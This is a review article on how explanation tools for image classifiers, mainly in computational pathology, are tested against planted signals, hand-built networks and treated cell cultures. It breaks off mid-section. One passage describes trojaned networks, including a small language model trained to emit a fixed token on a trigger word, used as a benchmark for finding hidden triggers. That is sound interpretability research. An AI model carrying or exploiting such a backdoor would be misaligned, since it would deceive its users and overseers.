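# Testing explanation tools for AI models when the right explanation is unknown: laboratory signals and clinical labels

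## What an explanation tool does and what its output can be checked against

An explanation tool is a method for identifying what a trained machine-learning model's output depends on. Researchers use these tools mostly on neural networks, because nobody can tell why a network made a prediction by reading the millions of numbers inside it. In medicine, the input is often an image, such as an X-ray, a photograph of cells in culture or, in computational pathology, a scan of a thin slice of stained tissue. A tool applied to a tissue classifier might colour each part of the scan by how much that part raised the predicted risk that a cancer will return. Checking the colouring is hard because, for most real tasks, nobody knows what the correct colouring would look like.

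*Deep Multiple Instance Learning Model to Predict Outcome of Pancreatic Cancer* (Truntzer, Ouahbi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty. The team trained a network on slides from 206 patients who had undergone surgery for pancreatic cancer in Besançon, France. The network gave each patient a score, and a cut-off on the score split the patients into two groups. At any given time, patients in the better group relapsed or died at 72% of the other group's rate. The team had chosen the cut-off to separate these patients well, so a better test is the result from 166 patients in a public American archive, where the same cut-off gave 63%. Two pathologists then examined the regions the network weighted most heavily. On the slides that the paper shows, these regions lay mainly in the fibrous tissue around the tumour and less in the tumour cells, but other slides showed other patterns. The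 pathologists found no consistent picture of relapse, and some of the patterns made no intuitive sense to them.

It is unclear what, if anything, has gone wrong. The network may have learned a sign of prognosis that pathologists have not yet described. It may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset for reasons unrelated to the disease, such as the way a laboratory stains its slides. The result in the American patients, whose slides had a slightly different stain, counts against a quirk specific to Besançon. The weights may also be a poor guide to what affected the score. Or there may be no clear pattern to find, because relapse depends on so much besides how the tissue looks.

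A model may well be using a sign that no one has described. Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a survival model on 27,300 slides and, when they analysed it, found an image feature consisting of tumour cells close to fat. Pathologists had independently defined a marker in which tumour cells touch fat directly, with no scar tissue or inflammation in between. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, compared the two. Of 175 published patches showing the model's feature, 117 met the pathologists' definition, and none of 125 patches without the feature did. However, the people who had defined the marker also made the comparison, and the match is loose. In cancers without direct contact, closeness to fat had no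 significant link to survival. *Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, a later analysis of more than 4,000 patients, still supports the connection, as it found direct contact more often in patients whom a deep learning model had rated as high-risk.

### Kinds of output

Explanation tools for images produce four main kinds of output.

- A **heatmap** gives each pixel or patch a score for its part in the output, which the tool computes from the network's gradients (how fast the output changes as each pixel changes) or by covering parts of the image and recording how far the output moves.
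- A **prototype** is a representative example, often a piece of a training image, which the tool presents as the thing that the new case resembles.
- A **concept** score measures how sensitive the output is to something that experts have a name for, such as dead tissue, after the tool has learned from labelled examples how the network represents it.
- A **counterfactual image** is an edited version of the input, as close to the original as possible, for which the model gives a different answer.

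Heatmaps and similar displays dominate in pathology, according to a review of over 100 studies by Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*. They show which regions matter to a model's prediction, but not which features of those regions matter. A gland could be highlighted because of its shape, its colour or the nuclei inside it. *SCALE* (2026), which describes a method for editing whole slides, argues for counterfactuals for this reason, since an edit shows which change in the tissue would alter the prediction. However, the image generator may not draw the change that the experimenter asked for. The evaluation in *CPathOGen* (2026) therefore requires that the requested change be measurable in the generated image before anyone uses the image to probe a model.

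### One label for thousands of patches

The maps in the pancreatic study came from multiple instance learning (MIL), a type of training widely used in pathology. A scanned slide is too large for a network to process in one piece, so software cuts it into patches; the Besançon slides yielded between 11,052 and 56,446 each. Nobody labels the individual patches, so MIL trains the network on one label for a whole bag of them, in this case the patient's outcome.

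Most MIL models combine the patches through attention, which *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) introduced as a weighted average with learned weights. In the notation of *GCE-MIL* (2026), an encoder turns patch $i$ into a list of numbers $h_i$, and a small scoring network gives it a score $z_i$. The model converts the scores into weights that are positive and sum to 1:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

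It then forms the average $\sum_i \alpha_i h_i$, and a classifier turns this average into one prediction for the slide. Colouring every patch by its $\alpha_i$ gives an attention map. (Truntzer and colleagues used a variant that first sorts the patches into ten groups by appearance and then weights the groups.)

How much a patch contributes to the slide's score depends on $h_i$ as well as on its attention weight. If the final classifier is linear, it multiplies the average by a fixed list of numbers $w$ and adds a constant, so patch $i$ contributes $\alpha_i (w \cdot h_i)$. A patch with weight 0.6 and $w \cdot h_i = 0$ contributes nothing, while a patch with weight 0.1 and $w \cdot h_i = 5$ contributes 0.5, yet the map shows the first one six times as bright. A heavily weighted patch can also lower the score, if $w \cdot h_i$ is negative. The 2018 paper says that high weights should "ideally"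 go to the patches that carry the label, and it treats attention only as a proxy for a patch-level score.

Later papers criticise attention more bluntly. *GCE-MIL* objects that training optimises the attention weights for accuracy alone, and people then reuse them as evidence. *CAR-MIL* (2026) adds that attention may focus on regions that correlate only spuriously with the label. In *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025) offer prototypes because, in their view, attention does not faithfully capture how the model decides. Each paper proposes a replacement, but the arithmetic above holds regardless.

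### Two notions of ground truth

Judging whether an explanation is wrong requires a reference to compare it with. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti distinguish two possible references in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026). The first is the set of features responsible for the label in the process that generated the data. The second is the set of features that actually influence the model's prediction, even if the model has learned the wrong relationships. We will call these data ground truth and model ground truth.

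The features a model uses can differ from the features that are informative, even when the model makes no mistakes. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a network that reached 100% accuracy on artificial images while using only the informative features in the corner and ignoring those in the centre.

Model ground truth has a simple definition in terms of interventions. If $f(x)$ is the model's output for image $x$, and $x \setminus S_j$ is the same image without part $S_j$, then the true importance of that part is

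$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

It is hard to test what a model would output without a given part of an image. If someone cuts a gland out of a tissue image, something has to fill the hole, and the filling may itself change the output. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this problem by using synthetic data, from which they can remove a part without leaving a trace. With real tissue images, even full access to the model is not enough to establish what it uses.

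Data ground truth is also ambiguous, because it can mean what defines a class in the world or what separates the classes in a particular dataset. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (Schirris, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) describes a stock example, an imagined classifier trained on photographs of cows in meadows and camels in deserts. Only the animal determines whether a photograph shows a cow, but in this dataset the background separates the classes just as well. The classifier has learned the background, so it passes tests on photographs from the same collection and fails on photographs from elsewhere.

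This classifier relies on the grass when it answers "cow" for a cow in a meadow. A heatmap that highlights the grass therefore explains the model correctly, even though grass is not part of a cow. An intuitive way to grade heatmaps is to measure their overlap with the outline of the object, but here that would give a higher score to a heatmap that wrongly highlights the animal. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) points out that such a comparison is correct only if the model really relies on the expected pixels.

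An explanation is faithful if it agrees with the model ground truth, and plausible if it agrees with what a human expert expects. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) notes that either can occur without the other, and gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing explanation for it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, that may be the worst outcome, because the judge will act on reasons the model never used. Plausibility also differs from agreement with the data ground truth, because experts can miss things. For example, tumour cells near fat carried information about survival whether or not a pathologist expected it.

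Which ground truth matters depends on the explanation's purpose. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* for Shapley values, which use a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among the input features. Calculating them requires estimating what the model would predict if some features were unknown. One version fills in the unknown features independently of the known ones, so it credits only the features the model uses. The other fills them in as they usually occur alongside the known ones. For the meadow classifier, this second version would give credit to the cow, because a cow in that dataset always appears with grass. Chen and colleagues found that the first version worked better for credit risk and the second for biological discovery. This makes sense because someone refused a loan needs to know what the lender's model used, while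 a biologist wants to know what goes with the disease.

### What a heatmap alone can reveal

Call a model sound if it uses features that bear on the label in the world, and an explanation accurate if it is faithful to the model. For a photograph of a cow in a meadow, the combinations are these:

| | Accurate explanation | Inaccurate explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound model** (uses the cow) | The cow lights up. The heatmap looks right, and nothing is wrong. | The grass lights up. The heatmap looks wrong, although the model is fine. |
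| **Unsound model** (uses the grass) | The grass lights up. The heatmap looks wrong and exposes a real fault. | The cow lights up. The heatmap looks right, and the fault stays hidden. |

A heatmap alone shows only whether the grass or the cow is highlighted. If the grass is highlighted, either the model or the tool has failed. If the cow is highlighted, either both worked or both failed and their errors cancelled out. An inaccurate tool could also highlight the sky, which is neither the region the model used nor the one it should have used. With tissue images, the observer knows even less, because nobody can say for certain which region the model should use. An unfamiliar highlighted region could come from a sound model and an accurate tool.

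Experiments have found cancelling errors. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned numbers in trained networks with random ones, and separately trained networks on random labels. Some heatmap methods produced much the same pictures as before. The team compared these methods to edge detection, which traces the outlines in an image without using a model. A tool like that will outline the cow whatever the network has learned. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the tested methods fully passed, and that many gave sensible-looking maps for networks that did no better than guessing. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that some of these results may be artefacts of the chosen tasks. If so, some methods were criticised unfairly, but someone looking at a single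 convincing heatmap still can't rule out cancelling errors.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) later tested observers directly in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained some models to depend on a planted shortcut, such as a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of children before puberty. They counted a model as dependent if adding the shortcut to other images moved more than 85% of them into the associated class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%. A user who doesn't suspect a shortcut would look at images without it, and on those images the explanations did not reliably distinguish dependent models from normal ones. Heatmaps also highlighted the shortcut in models that did not use it.

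The same team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The explanations helped expose bad models only when participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. Even then, only the concept-based tool helped, and only when the shortcuts were visible. In medicine, such a warning may be hard to give, because a model may have shortcuts available that no one would think to look for. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites work in which networks predicted patients' race from scans where human experts could see no sign of it.

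*Do Foundation Models See Biology?* (2026) observes that pathologists judge attention maps almost entirely by eye, and their verdicts vary from one reviewer to the next. Because the right explanation is unknown, researchers have tried several substitutes for it. They plant a signal in the images, or photograph cell cultures after giving some of them a known treatment. They also compare explanations with clinical labels, with the judgement of histopathologists (specialists in diseased tissue), or with a second measurement of the same tissue, such as a map of gene activity. Other tests use only the model. For instance, researchers remove the parts of an image that a heatmap ranks highest and measure how much the model's output changes.

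## Test images in which the informative feature was planted

When nobody knows the right explanation for a task, experimenters can create a task where they do. In a planted-signal test, they alter a set of images so that only the alteration predicts the label, train a network until it is accurate, and check whether an explanation tool highlights the alteration. If a small watermark is the only difference between two classes, a network that can tell them apart must be using the watermark. The experimenters thus control the data ground truth and infer the model ground truth from it, which is valid only if nothing else in the images predicts the label.

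### Forcing a network to use the planted feature

Adding a watermark to every image of one class does not ensure that the network relies on it, because the network can still learn the task from whatever distinguished the classes before. An earlier test by Adebayo and colleagues had this problem. They placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched the label perfectly, and took the background to be the correct explanation. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on those images and found that it did well with the background alone, the animal alone or both together, so a heatmap that highlighted the dog might have been right.

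Zhou and colleagues solve this by making the original content of the images useless. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Reassign the labels. Each image keeps its label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the other one. At $r = 0.5$ the labels are coin tosses, and nothing in the original photograph predicts them. In general, a network that ignores the alteration can expect an accuracy of at most $p^* = \max(r, 1-r)$.
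2. Alter the images according to their new labels, for example by adding a watermark to all the positive ones. The alteration has to be local, so that it changes some pixels and leaves the others alone.
3. Train a network and test it on new images. If its accuracy is well above $p^*$, it must have used the alteration. Luck is not a serious alternative: on 200 test images with coin-toss labels, the chance of guessing 95% correctly is below 1 in $10^{40}$.
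4. Measure how much of the explanation's credit falls on the set $F$ of pixels that the alteration can affect. If $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, this share is

$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

For a nearly perfect network trained at $r = 0.5$, the share should be close to 1.

A missing feature can be as informative as a present one. Suppose positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom. A network may classify an image as negative because its top edge is bare, and a heatmap that highlights the bare edge is then correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore include in the set $F$ every region that any of the alterations could change, whatever the image's class.

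An accurate network may still ignore some of the planted pixels, like the one in *AttributionLab* that used only the corner. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) concede in *XAI-TRIS* that a heatmap of only the pixels the network uses would be equally correct. One arm of the letter may be enough to tell a T from an L. A network can also use a by-product of planting the feature. Pasting a bright shape onto a photograph raises the image's average brightness, and if the shapes differ in area, brightness alone could separate the classes.

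Credit outside the altered area can also be legitimate. It is hard to tell whether someone has brightened a patch of a photograph without looking at the rest of the photograph, so an accurate network may well compare the patch with untouched pixels. Expecting nearly all the credit to fall inside the altered area is safe for a watermark but doubtful for a change in brightness or hue.

New tests still depend on the same inference. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) pasted circles, squares and triangles, some filled and some empty, onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes shared the same range of backgrounds, and the networks reached about 99% accuracy. The team concludes that it can "reasonably assume" the networks decide by the shape. The backgrounds cannot help, but a network could tell a filled circle from an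 empty one by looking only at its centre. The team used the whole shape as the reference when it graded other measures of heatmap quality, so a heatmap of the centre alone would have scored lower even if it was faithful.

### Results on photographs, simple scenes and hidden triggers

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs of each of eight bird species. They trained 100 networks, each on two similar species with randomised labels, and planted a watermark, noise, a blur, or a change in brightness or hue in the images. They then tried five tools on the 70 networks that passed 95% accuracy. Three use the network's internals: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and Grad-CAM (which uses gradients to weight the network's internal feature maps). The other two, LIME and SHAP, hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. LIME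 fits a simple linear model to the results, and SHAP uses them to estimate Shapley values.

No tool consistently put nearly all its credit on the altered pixels. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% there when the altered area covered 40% of the image. A random map would have scored about 40%. The tools were also better at finding a watermark that was present than at showing that its absence had determined the model's prediction. In further runs that varied how visible the alterations were, SHAP found large watermarks more easily than small ones. This is a drawback because people most need help with artefacts they cannot see themselves.

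The team also raised $r$ so that the networks could make some use of the birds. At $r = 0.8$, a network can reach 80% accuracy from the bird alone and 100% from the alteration. Splitting the gain in accuracy by the Shapley rule gives the alteration at least $1.5 - r$, or 70%, of the credit. SHAP's maps followed this pattern only for watermarks, although SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values. Some of the shortfall for brightness and hue could be legitimate credit for the surroundings, but the watermark results are harder to explain this way.

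Zhou and colleagues also tested attention weights, using beer reviews with randomised labels. They changed every article in the reviews labelled positive to "the" and every article in those labelled negative to "a". Networks trained on these reviews reached over 97% accuracy. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but received an average of only 10.3% of the attention over 11 training runs. This share may have been low because the networks read the whole review before applying attention, so the representation of a neighbouring word could already contain the information about the article. That explanation would not apply to the simplest MIL models in pathology, which encode each patch separately.

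A watermark is a single cue, but a network may combine several. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* examined such cases with SMERF, a benchmark of small black images that contain up to three white objects: a letter A or B, a large box and a small box. The experimenters chose a rule, labelled the images by it and trained a network. They then tested the network on every combination of objects that the rule covers, which is a stronger check than overall accuracy because a network that had learned a different rule would fail on some combinations.

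Two of the seven rules were simple, meaning a single object decided the label, and the other five were complex. Under one complex rule, the large box decides the label if the small box is present, and the letter decides it otherwise. The benchmark counts a heatmap as successful if more than half of its credit falls on the relevant objects. With simple rules, most of the ten tools passed on average, but the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did not. With complex rules, every tool's average fell. Only one variant of one tool succeeded on all the combinations of a complex rule, and it did so for just one rule.

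Even when the rule was simple, the tools gave more credit to irrelevant objects when more of them were visible. Integrated gradients, one of the best tools, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. It highlighted essentially every object whatever the rule, so a viewer could not have worked out which rule the network followed. Scores fell further when the experimenters replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. In the worst cases, all the tools then scored far below the halfway mark, even for simple rules.

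A trojan is a more deliberate kind of planted shortcut, in which someone trains a network to give a chosen answer whenever a small pattern, the trigger, appears in the image. In 2023, Casper and colleagues used trojans to test 16 tools from Captum, a software library of explanation methods. They compared each heatmap, pixel by pixel, with a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Most tools usually matched the mask better than an edge detector did, but all except one almost always matched it worse than a blank map of zeros.

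A heatmap can be informative and still score worse than a blank map, because this measure heavily penalises faint credit spread over a large area. Suppose the trigger covers 5% of the image. The blank map is wrong by 1 on those pixels, so its average error is 0.05. A heatmap that gives the trigger 1 and every other pixel 0.1 has an average error of $0.95 \times 0.1 = 0.095$, nearly twice as much, although anyone looking at it would spot the trigger at once. Still, the blank map is easy to beat, since highlighting a single pixel of the trigger and nothing else would be enough.

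Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, ran a similar test on a small language model. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to reply with one fixed token whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. They made two versions, one of which responded to the trigger more reliably but was worse at other tasks. On the more reliable version, a tool that removes one token at a time and records the change in output gave the trigger all the credit. Sampled Shapley values gave it 67%, and integrated gradients only 4%. Lee and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients does badly because its path passes through points between one token and another, where no real text exists. On the less reliable version, the five tools tested ranked in the same order, but even the best gave the trigger only 8%. A low score in such a test may therefore depend as much on how firmly the behaviour was planted as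 on the tool.

Researchers have also planted signals in images that imitate pathology slides. In *A Dataset Generation Framework for Evaluating Megapixel Image Classifiers & their Explanations*, Machiraju, Plevritis and Mallick present MISO, a generator of very large images with known objects in them. One of its six synthetic datasets has large shapes that contain scattered discs in one class only, much as healthy tissue may contain patches of cancer cells. A seventh dataset uses the outlines of cells from 184 images of two types of lung cancer. The networks process one patch at a time, and each patch inherits the label of the whole image (a "population label"), whether or not it contains anything relevant.

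A network with attention produced maps that picked out the planted objects in all seven datasets, while an ordinary convolutional network did so in only one. The networks may differ in how explainable they are, but two other things could also explain this gap. First, Machiraju and colleagues discarded every patch that scored less than twice the average of its map, which removes everything from an evenly coloured map. The ordinary network's scores in the six failed datasets match those that the team assigned to blank maps. Second, by the team's own reading, the ordinary network classified the patches of most datasets almost at random, so it may have had nothing to explain. The team also says that it measures plausibility and not faithfulness, so the result applies only to plausibility.

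### Suppressor variables

All these tests treat credit assigned outside the planted area as an error. This is questionable because a good model also uses suppressor variables, which are features that are unrelated to the label but help cancel noise in other features.

The smallest example has two measurements. Let $y$ be the signal that the model should recover and $d$ a disturbance that is independent of it:

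$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The best model is $f = x_1 - x_2$, which equals $y$ exactly. If $y = 1$ and the disturbance $d = 3$, then $x_1 = 4$, $x_2 = 3$ and the output is 1. A common tool, input times gradient, multiplies each input by the rate at which the output changes with it. The rates here are $+1$ and $-1$, so the tool gives $x_1$ a score of 4 and $x_2$ a score of $-3$, even though $x_2$ alone carries no information about $y$. If $d$ were 300, the scores would be 301 and $-300$, and the output would still be 1.

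Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a medical example. A model might predict epilepsy from activity in one brain region and use a recording from an unaffected region to remove noise. An explanation tool may highlight both regions, and a doctor could then think the healthy one is involved in the disease.

Haufe, Wilming, Clark and their colleagues call this a false positive. In their definition, a feature is important only if it is statistically associated with the label, and $x_2$ is not. They argue that users of explanation tools often expect to learn which features are related to the outcome. They also object to using faithfulness as the standard, because a faithful explanation can give a suppressor any amount of credit.

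The opposing view is that an explanation should be true to the model, and this model does use $x_2$. The removal formula from the previous section supports this view. Setting $x_2$ to zero raises the output from 1 to 4, so the importance of $x_2$ is $1 - 4 = -3$, the same value that input times gradient gave. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) also define the reference answers in *WOMBAT*, a benchmark for models of molecules, as explanations that are true to the model. An engineer would want this kind of explanation in the epilepsy case, because a fault in the noise recording would spoil the predictions.

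The suppressor still gets some credit under the version of Shapley values that respects how features occur together in the data, which Chen and colleagues found better suited to biological discovery. Suppose $y$ and $d$ are normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. Someone who knows only that $x_1 = 4$ should guess that $y$ is 2, and someone who knows only $x_2$ should guess 0. If $x_1$ is revealed first, it adds 2 and $x_2$ then adds $-1$. If $x_2$ is revealed first, it adds 0 and $x_1$ then adds 1. Averaging over the two orders gives 1.5 to $x_1$ and $-0.5$ to the suppressor, $x_2$.

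For a linear model, a method that Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014 replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. In the example, the output is $y$, so $x_1$ gets $\text{Var}(y)$ and $x_2$ gets zero. These values show which inputs vary with the model's output, so the zero would badly mislead someone who wanted to know what would happen if $x_2$ changed.

The score of $-3$ is therefore not an error if the tool is meant to report what the model uses. But the critics are right if someone reads the heatmap as a map of the disease. Most displays make that misreading easy because they show only the size of each score, not its sign. A viewer would see 4 and 3 and could not tell that the model subtracts one from the other.

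### Tests with suppressors in the background

XAI-TRIS measures how often this happens in images. Clark and colleagues generated sets of 40,000 small images that contain a T or an L on a noisy background. In the easiest task, the T always appears near one corner and the L near the opposite one. In harder tasks, the shapes move and rotate, or both appear and the label depends on whether one is bright and the other dark. The background is independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing gives neighbouring pixels similar noise. A pixel just outside the shape therefore acts like $x_2$, because it carries the noise without the signal, and a network can use it to remove noise from the pixels inside.

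The team tested 16 tools on three kinds of network. Smoothing the background lowered the scores in most cases, and no tool was best in every case. Networks that solved the same task about equally well could produce very different heatmaps. A simple edge filter beat nearly all the tools when the background was smooth and the figure's position varied, or when the label depended on the combination of bright and dark.

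The edge filter had an advantage that it would not have on most medical images, because the moving figures had to be conspicuous for the networks to learn the task, and sharp edges stand out on a smooth background. The tools may have scored lower because they explained the networks wrongly, or because the networks did use the background, as they had reason to. If they did, a tool that correctly reported this would still score lower, because the benchmark measures agreement with the data ground truth. Its scores therefore do not show how much of the credit given to the background was faithful to the networks.

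Gjølbye and colleagues tried to reduce the misplaced credit with PatternLocal. This method starts from a local linear approximation of the network, such as one produced by LIME, and applies the covariance idea to training images that resemble the one being explained. They first show that the problem persists in a non-linear model. In their example, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and the label is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The best model computes $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. Its gradient with respect to the suppressor $x_3$ is $s_1 - s_2$, which is almost never zero, while PatternLocal assigns $x_3$ no credit.

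On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation tools in the two harder tasks, but with moving figures on a smooth background it did no better than the edge filters, and sometimes worse. The team tuned every tool's settings against the known answers on a separate set of images. That makes the comparison fair, but a hospital would not have those answers. PatternLocal also needs access to training data and works best if the images line up, as standard medical views do.

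Brain scans offer a more realistic background. Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, took slices from MRI scans of about 1,000 healthy young adults and added three to five artificial lesions to each slice. The lesions resemble white matter hyperintensities, bright spots that become more common with age. Each slice had either only rounded or only irregular lesions, and the network had to classify the slice by lesion shape. The team preferred artificial lesions to ones outlined by experts because it does not consider expert annotations a stable reference.

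Before this task, some of the networks had learned to classify everyday photographs, and others to tell men's brain scans from women's. Nearly all then classified the lesions with over 90% accuracy. The team scored each heatmap by taking its brightest pixels, as many as there were lesion pixels, and calculating the fraction that lay inside the lesions. Across 2,371 images that all the networks classified correctly, individual scores ranged from very good to very poor. Among equally accurate networks, every tool produced better heatmaps for those that had started with brain scans.

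Oliveira and colleagues conclude that a heatmap for any single patient is highly uncertain. Part of the variation may reflect real differences in which parts of the image the networks used. All the lesions on a slice are of the same type, so a network needs to examine only one of them. The heatmaps often missed some lesions and scored lower as a result, but a heatmap that showed only the lesion the network used would be faithful. Similarly, the networks first trained on photographs may have relied more on the surrounding brain, in which case their heatmaps correctly highlighted it.

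Gjølbye and colleagues used a version of these scans as their second test. In the examples they show, PatternLocal matched the lesions better than LIME did, and the edge filters failed because these lesions have no clear edges. This supports the suspicion that the filters succeeded on XAI-TRIS because the figures there have sharp outlines.

The next step is to make the lesions more realistic. Wilming, Ozseker and colleagues (2026), in *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images*, trained image generators to draw a lesion inside a chosen box on a healthy scan and leave every pixel outside it unchanged. They have so far evaluated only the images and have not tested explanation tools on them. By a standard measure of similarity between sets of images, the generated scans were about as far from the scans with lesions as healthy scans were, or slightly further.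 The unchanged brain around the box dominates this measure, so it may be a poor guide to how realistic the lesions are. A more basic limit is that the generators were trained on the artificial lesions of the 2024 dataset. They can vary those lesions but have not yet been trained on lesions from patients.

### Networks built by hand

Training always leaves some doubt about what a network has learned. Researchers can avoid this by setting every weight by hand, so that they know the network's rule exactly. If an explanation then departs from that rule, the error comes from the explanation tool.

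Lee and colleagues built such networks for short lists of numbers, each designed to isolate one kind of behaviour. The simplest returns a weighted sum of its inputs, and all the tools explained it almost perfectly. In another, some inputs cancel the effect of others. Integrated gradients and input times gradient had a mean squared error of 0.175 on this network, compared with 0.055 for sampled Shapley values. This is probably because cancelling an input pushes part of the network into a flat region where the gradient is zero, so these tools assign no importance to either input. The tools differed more on a network that computes a logical OR, where input times gradient had an error of 3.287 and integrated gradients had none.

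Tests on these networks also revealed a software fault. DeepLIFT, a tool that compares a network's activity on an input with its activity on a reference input, should have had zero error on one of them, but its error was 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the problem to the Captum library, which applied a normalising step in the wrong place. Once they corrected this, the error fell to zero. If the network had been trained, the obvious suspicion would have been that it had learned something odd.

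WOMBAT applies the idea to chemistry. Each of its 14 networks takes a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines, and detects one particular group of atoms. The hand-set weights let information pass from atom to atom only where the atoms and bonds match that group. The network outputs yes if at least one atom ends up with all the required signals. Matuszek and colleagues ran each network on more than 5 million real molecules without the group, and on molecules that contain it, and found no errors.

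Of the seven tools they tried, integrated gradients came closest to perfect explanations. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, both designed for this type of network, mostly did no better than chance. Because the weights are known, the team could trace some failures to their causes. PGExplainer relies on each atom's final representation, which in these networks is often zero for relevant and irrelevant atoms alike. In two molecules, integrated gradients gave a carbon atom outside the pattern more credit than some atoms inside it, although that carbon had no effect on the answer. The tool adds up gradients along a path from the blank molecule to the real one, and on the part of that path near the decision threshold, strengthening the carbon's signal does raise the output.

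How well a tool explains a network can depend as much on how the network is built as on what it outputs. Matuszek and colleagues built two networks that detect the same pattern and give identical answers on real molecules. Integrated gradients explained one perfectly, but for the other it also credited neighbouring atoms, because that network performs redundant calculations on them. Changing only the networks' final step, without changing their decisions, made input times gradient and the plain gradient fail.

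Even when every weight is known, the experimenters have to decide what counts as important. If a molecule contains the pattern twice, deleting either copy alone leaves the answer unchanged, so the removal formula assigns no importance to either. WOMBAT's reference answers mark both as important, which is a reasonable choice but isn't determined by the network.

Hand-built networks provide this certainty but are less realistic than trained ones. When Lee and colleagues replaced the hand-built network that had cancelling inputs with a trained one, integrated gradients had only about a third of the error. They suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many units, which would mean that the hand-built network exaggerates the weakness. Matuszek and colleagues make no claim about how often the failures they found occur in trained networks, and they advise against using WOMBAT to rank tools.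 Its patterns also exclude rings of atoms, which standard networks of this type cannot reliably detect. Above all, building a network by hand requires knowing the rule in advance, and nobody knows the rule for a task such as predicting relapse from a tissue slide.

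## Treated and untreated cell cultures as a test of explanation tools

Images of cell cultures are a compromise between images with a planted signal and images from patients. A biologist fills a plate of small wells with cells of one type, adds a compound to some of the wells, then stains all the wells and photographs them under a microscope. The biologist chooses the cell line, the compound, the dose and the stain, and knows which wells received the compound. If the wells were otherwise alike, the compound must have caused any systematic difference between the two groups of images, so a classifier that can tell the groups apart must be using an effect of the compound.

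But the experimenter does not choose what that effect looks like. A watermark has the same pixels every time, whereas a drug can change the shape, texture or number of cells, and may affect only some of them. The experimenter therefore knows only part of the data ground truth. Researchers can learn more from the test by using a positive control, here a compound whose effect is already established. If that effect is visible in the images and the classifier relies on it, an explanation tool that does not show it has failed.

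### A prototype network for cells of the blood-brain barrier

Blanchard, Delézay and colleagues, in *Delving into the Explainability of Prototype-Based CNN for Biological Cell Analysis* (2024), studied endothelial cells from the blood-brain barrier, which keeps many toxic molecules in the blood from reaching the brain. They treated one population of cells with 100 ng/mL of TNF-α, a signalling protein involved in inflammation, and left another untreated. TNF-α disturbs the junctions between these cells, so the team proposed it as a positive control for disorganised endothelial tissue. They stained the nuclei and the actin, a protein whose filaments maintain a cell's shape, and cut their photographs into more than 3,000 smaller images.

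Only the wells had labels, so each cell inherited the label of its well. The team expected some of these labels to be wrong, because some treated cells would look healthy and some untreated ones would look affected. The team did not know in advance what TNF-α does to actin, and they had the network classify cells in order to find out.

They adapted ProtoPNet, a prototype network that had done well at recognising birds. It classifies an image in three steps.

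1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid, in which each entry $z$ is a list of numbers describing one region.
2. A prototype layer measures the distance $d$ between each entry and each stored prototype $p_j$, and keeps the best match:

$$g_j = \max_z \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

3. A final layer multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to give each class a score.

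With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, for instance, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7, and a squared distance of 100 scores 0.01. Training pulls at least one region of every image towards a prototype of its own class and pushes all its regions away from the other class's prototypes. At regular intervals, the algorithm also replaces each prototype with the nearest region from a training image of the same class. Users can therefore see the real pieces of cells that the network compares new cells with.

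When Blanchard and colleagues trained the network on unaltered images, one of the ten prototypes per class resembled the background. They considered this prototype biologically meaningless and made three changes to the design.

They first used existing software to outline each cell, then added a large constant to the distance for every region outside the outline. By the formula above, this reduces the similarity there to almost zero, so the background can no longer match a prototype.

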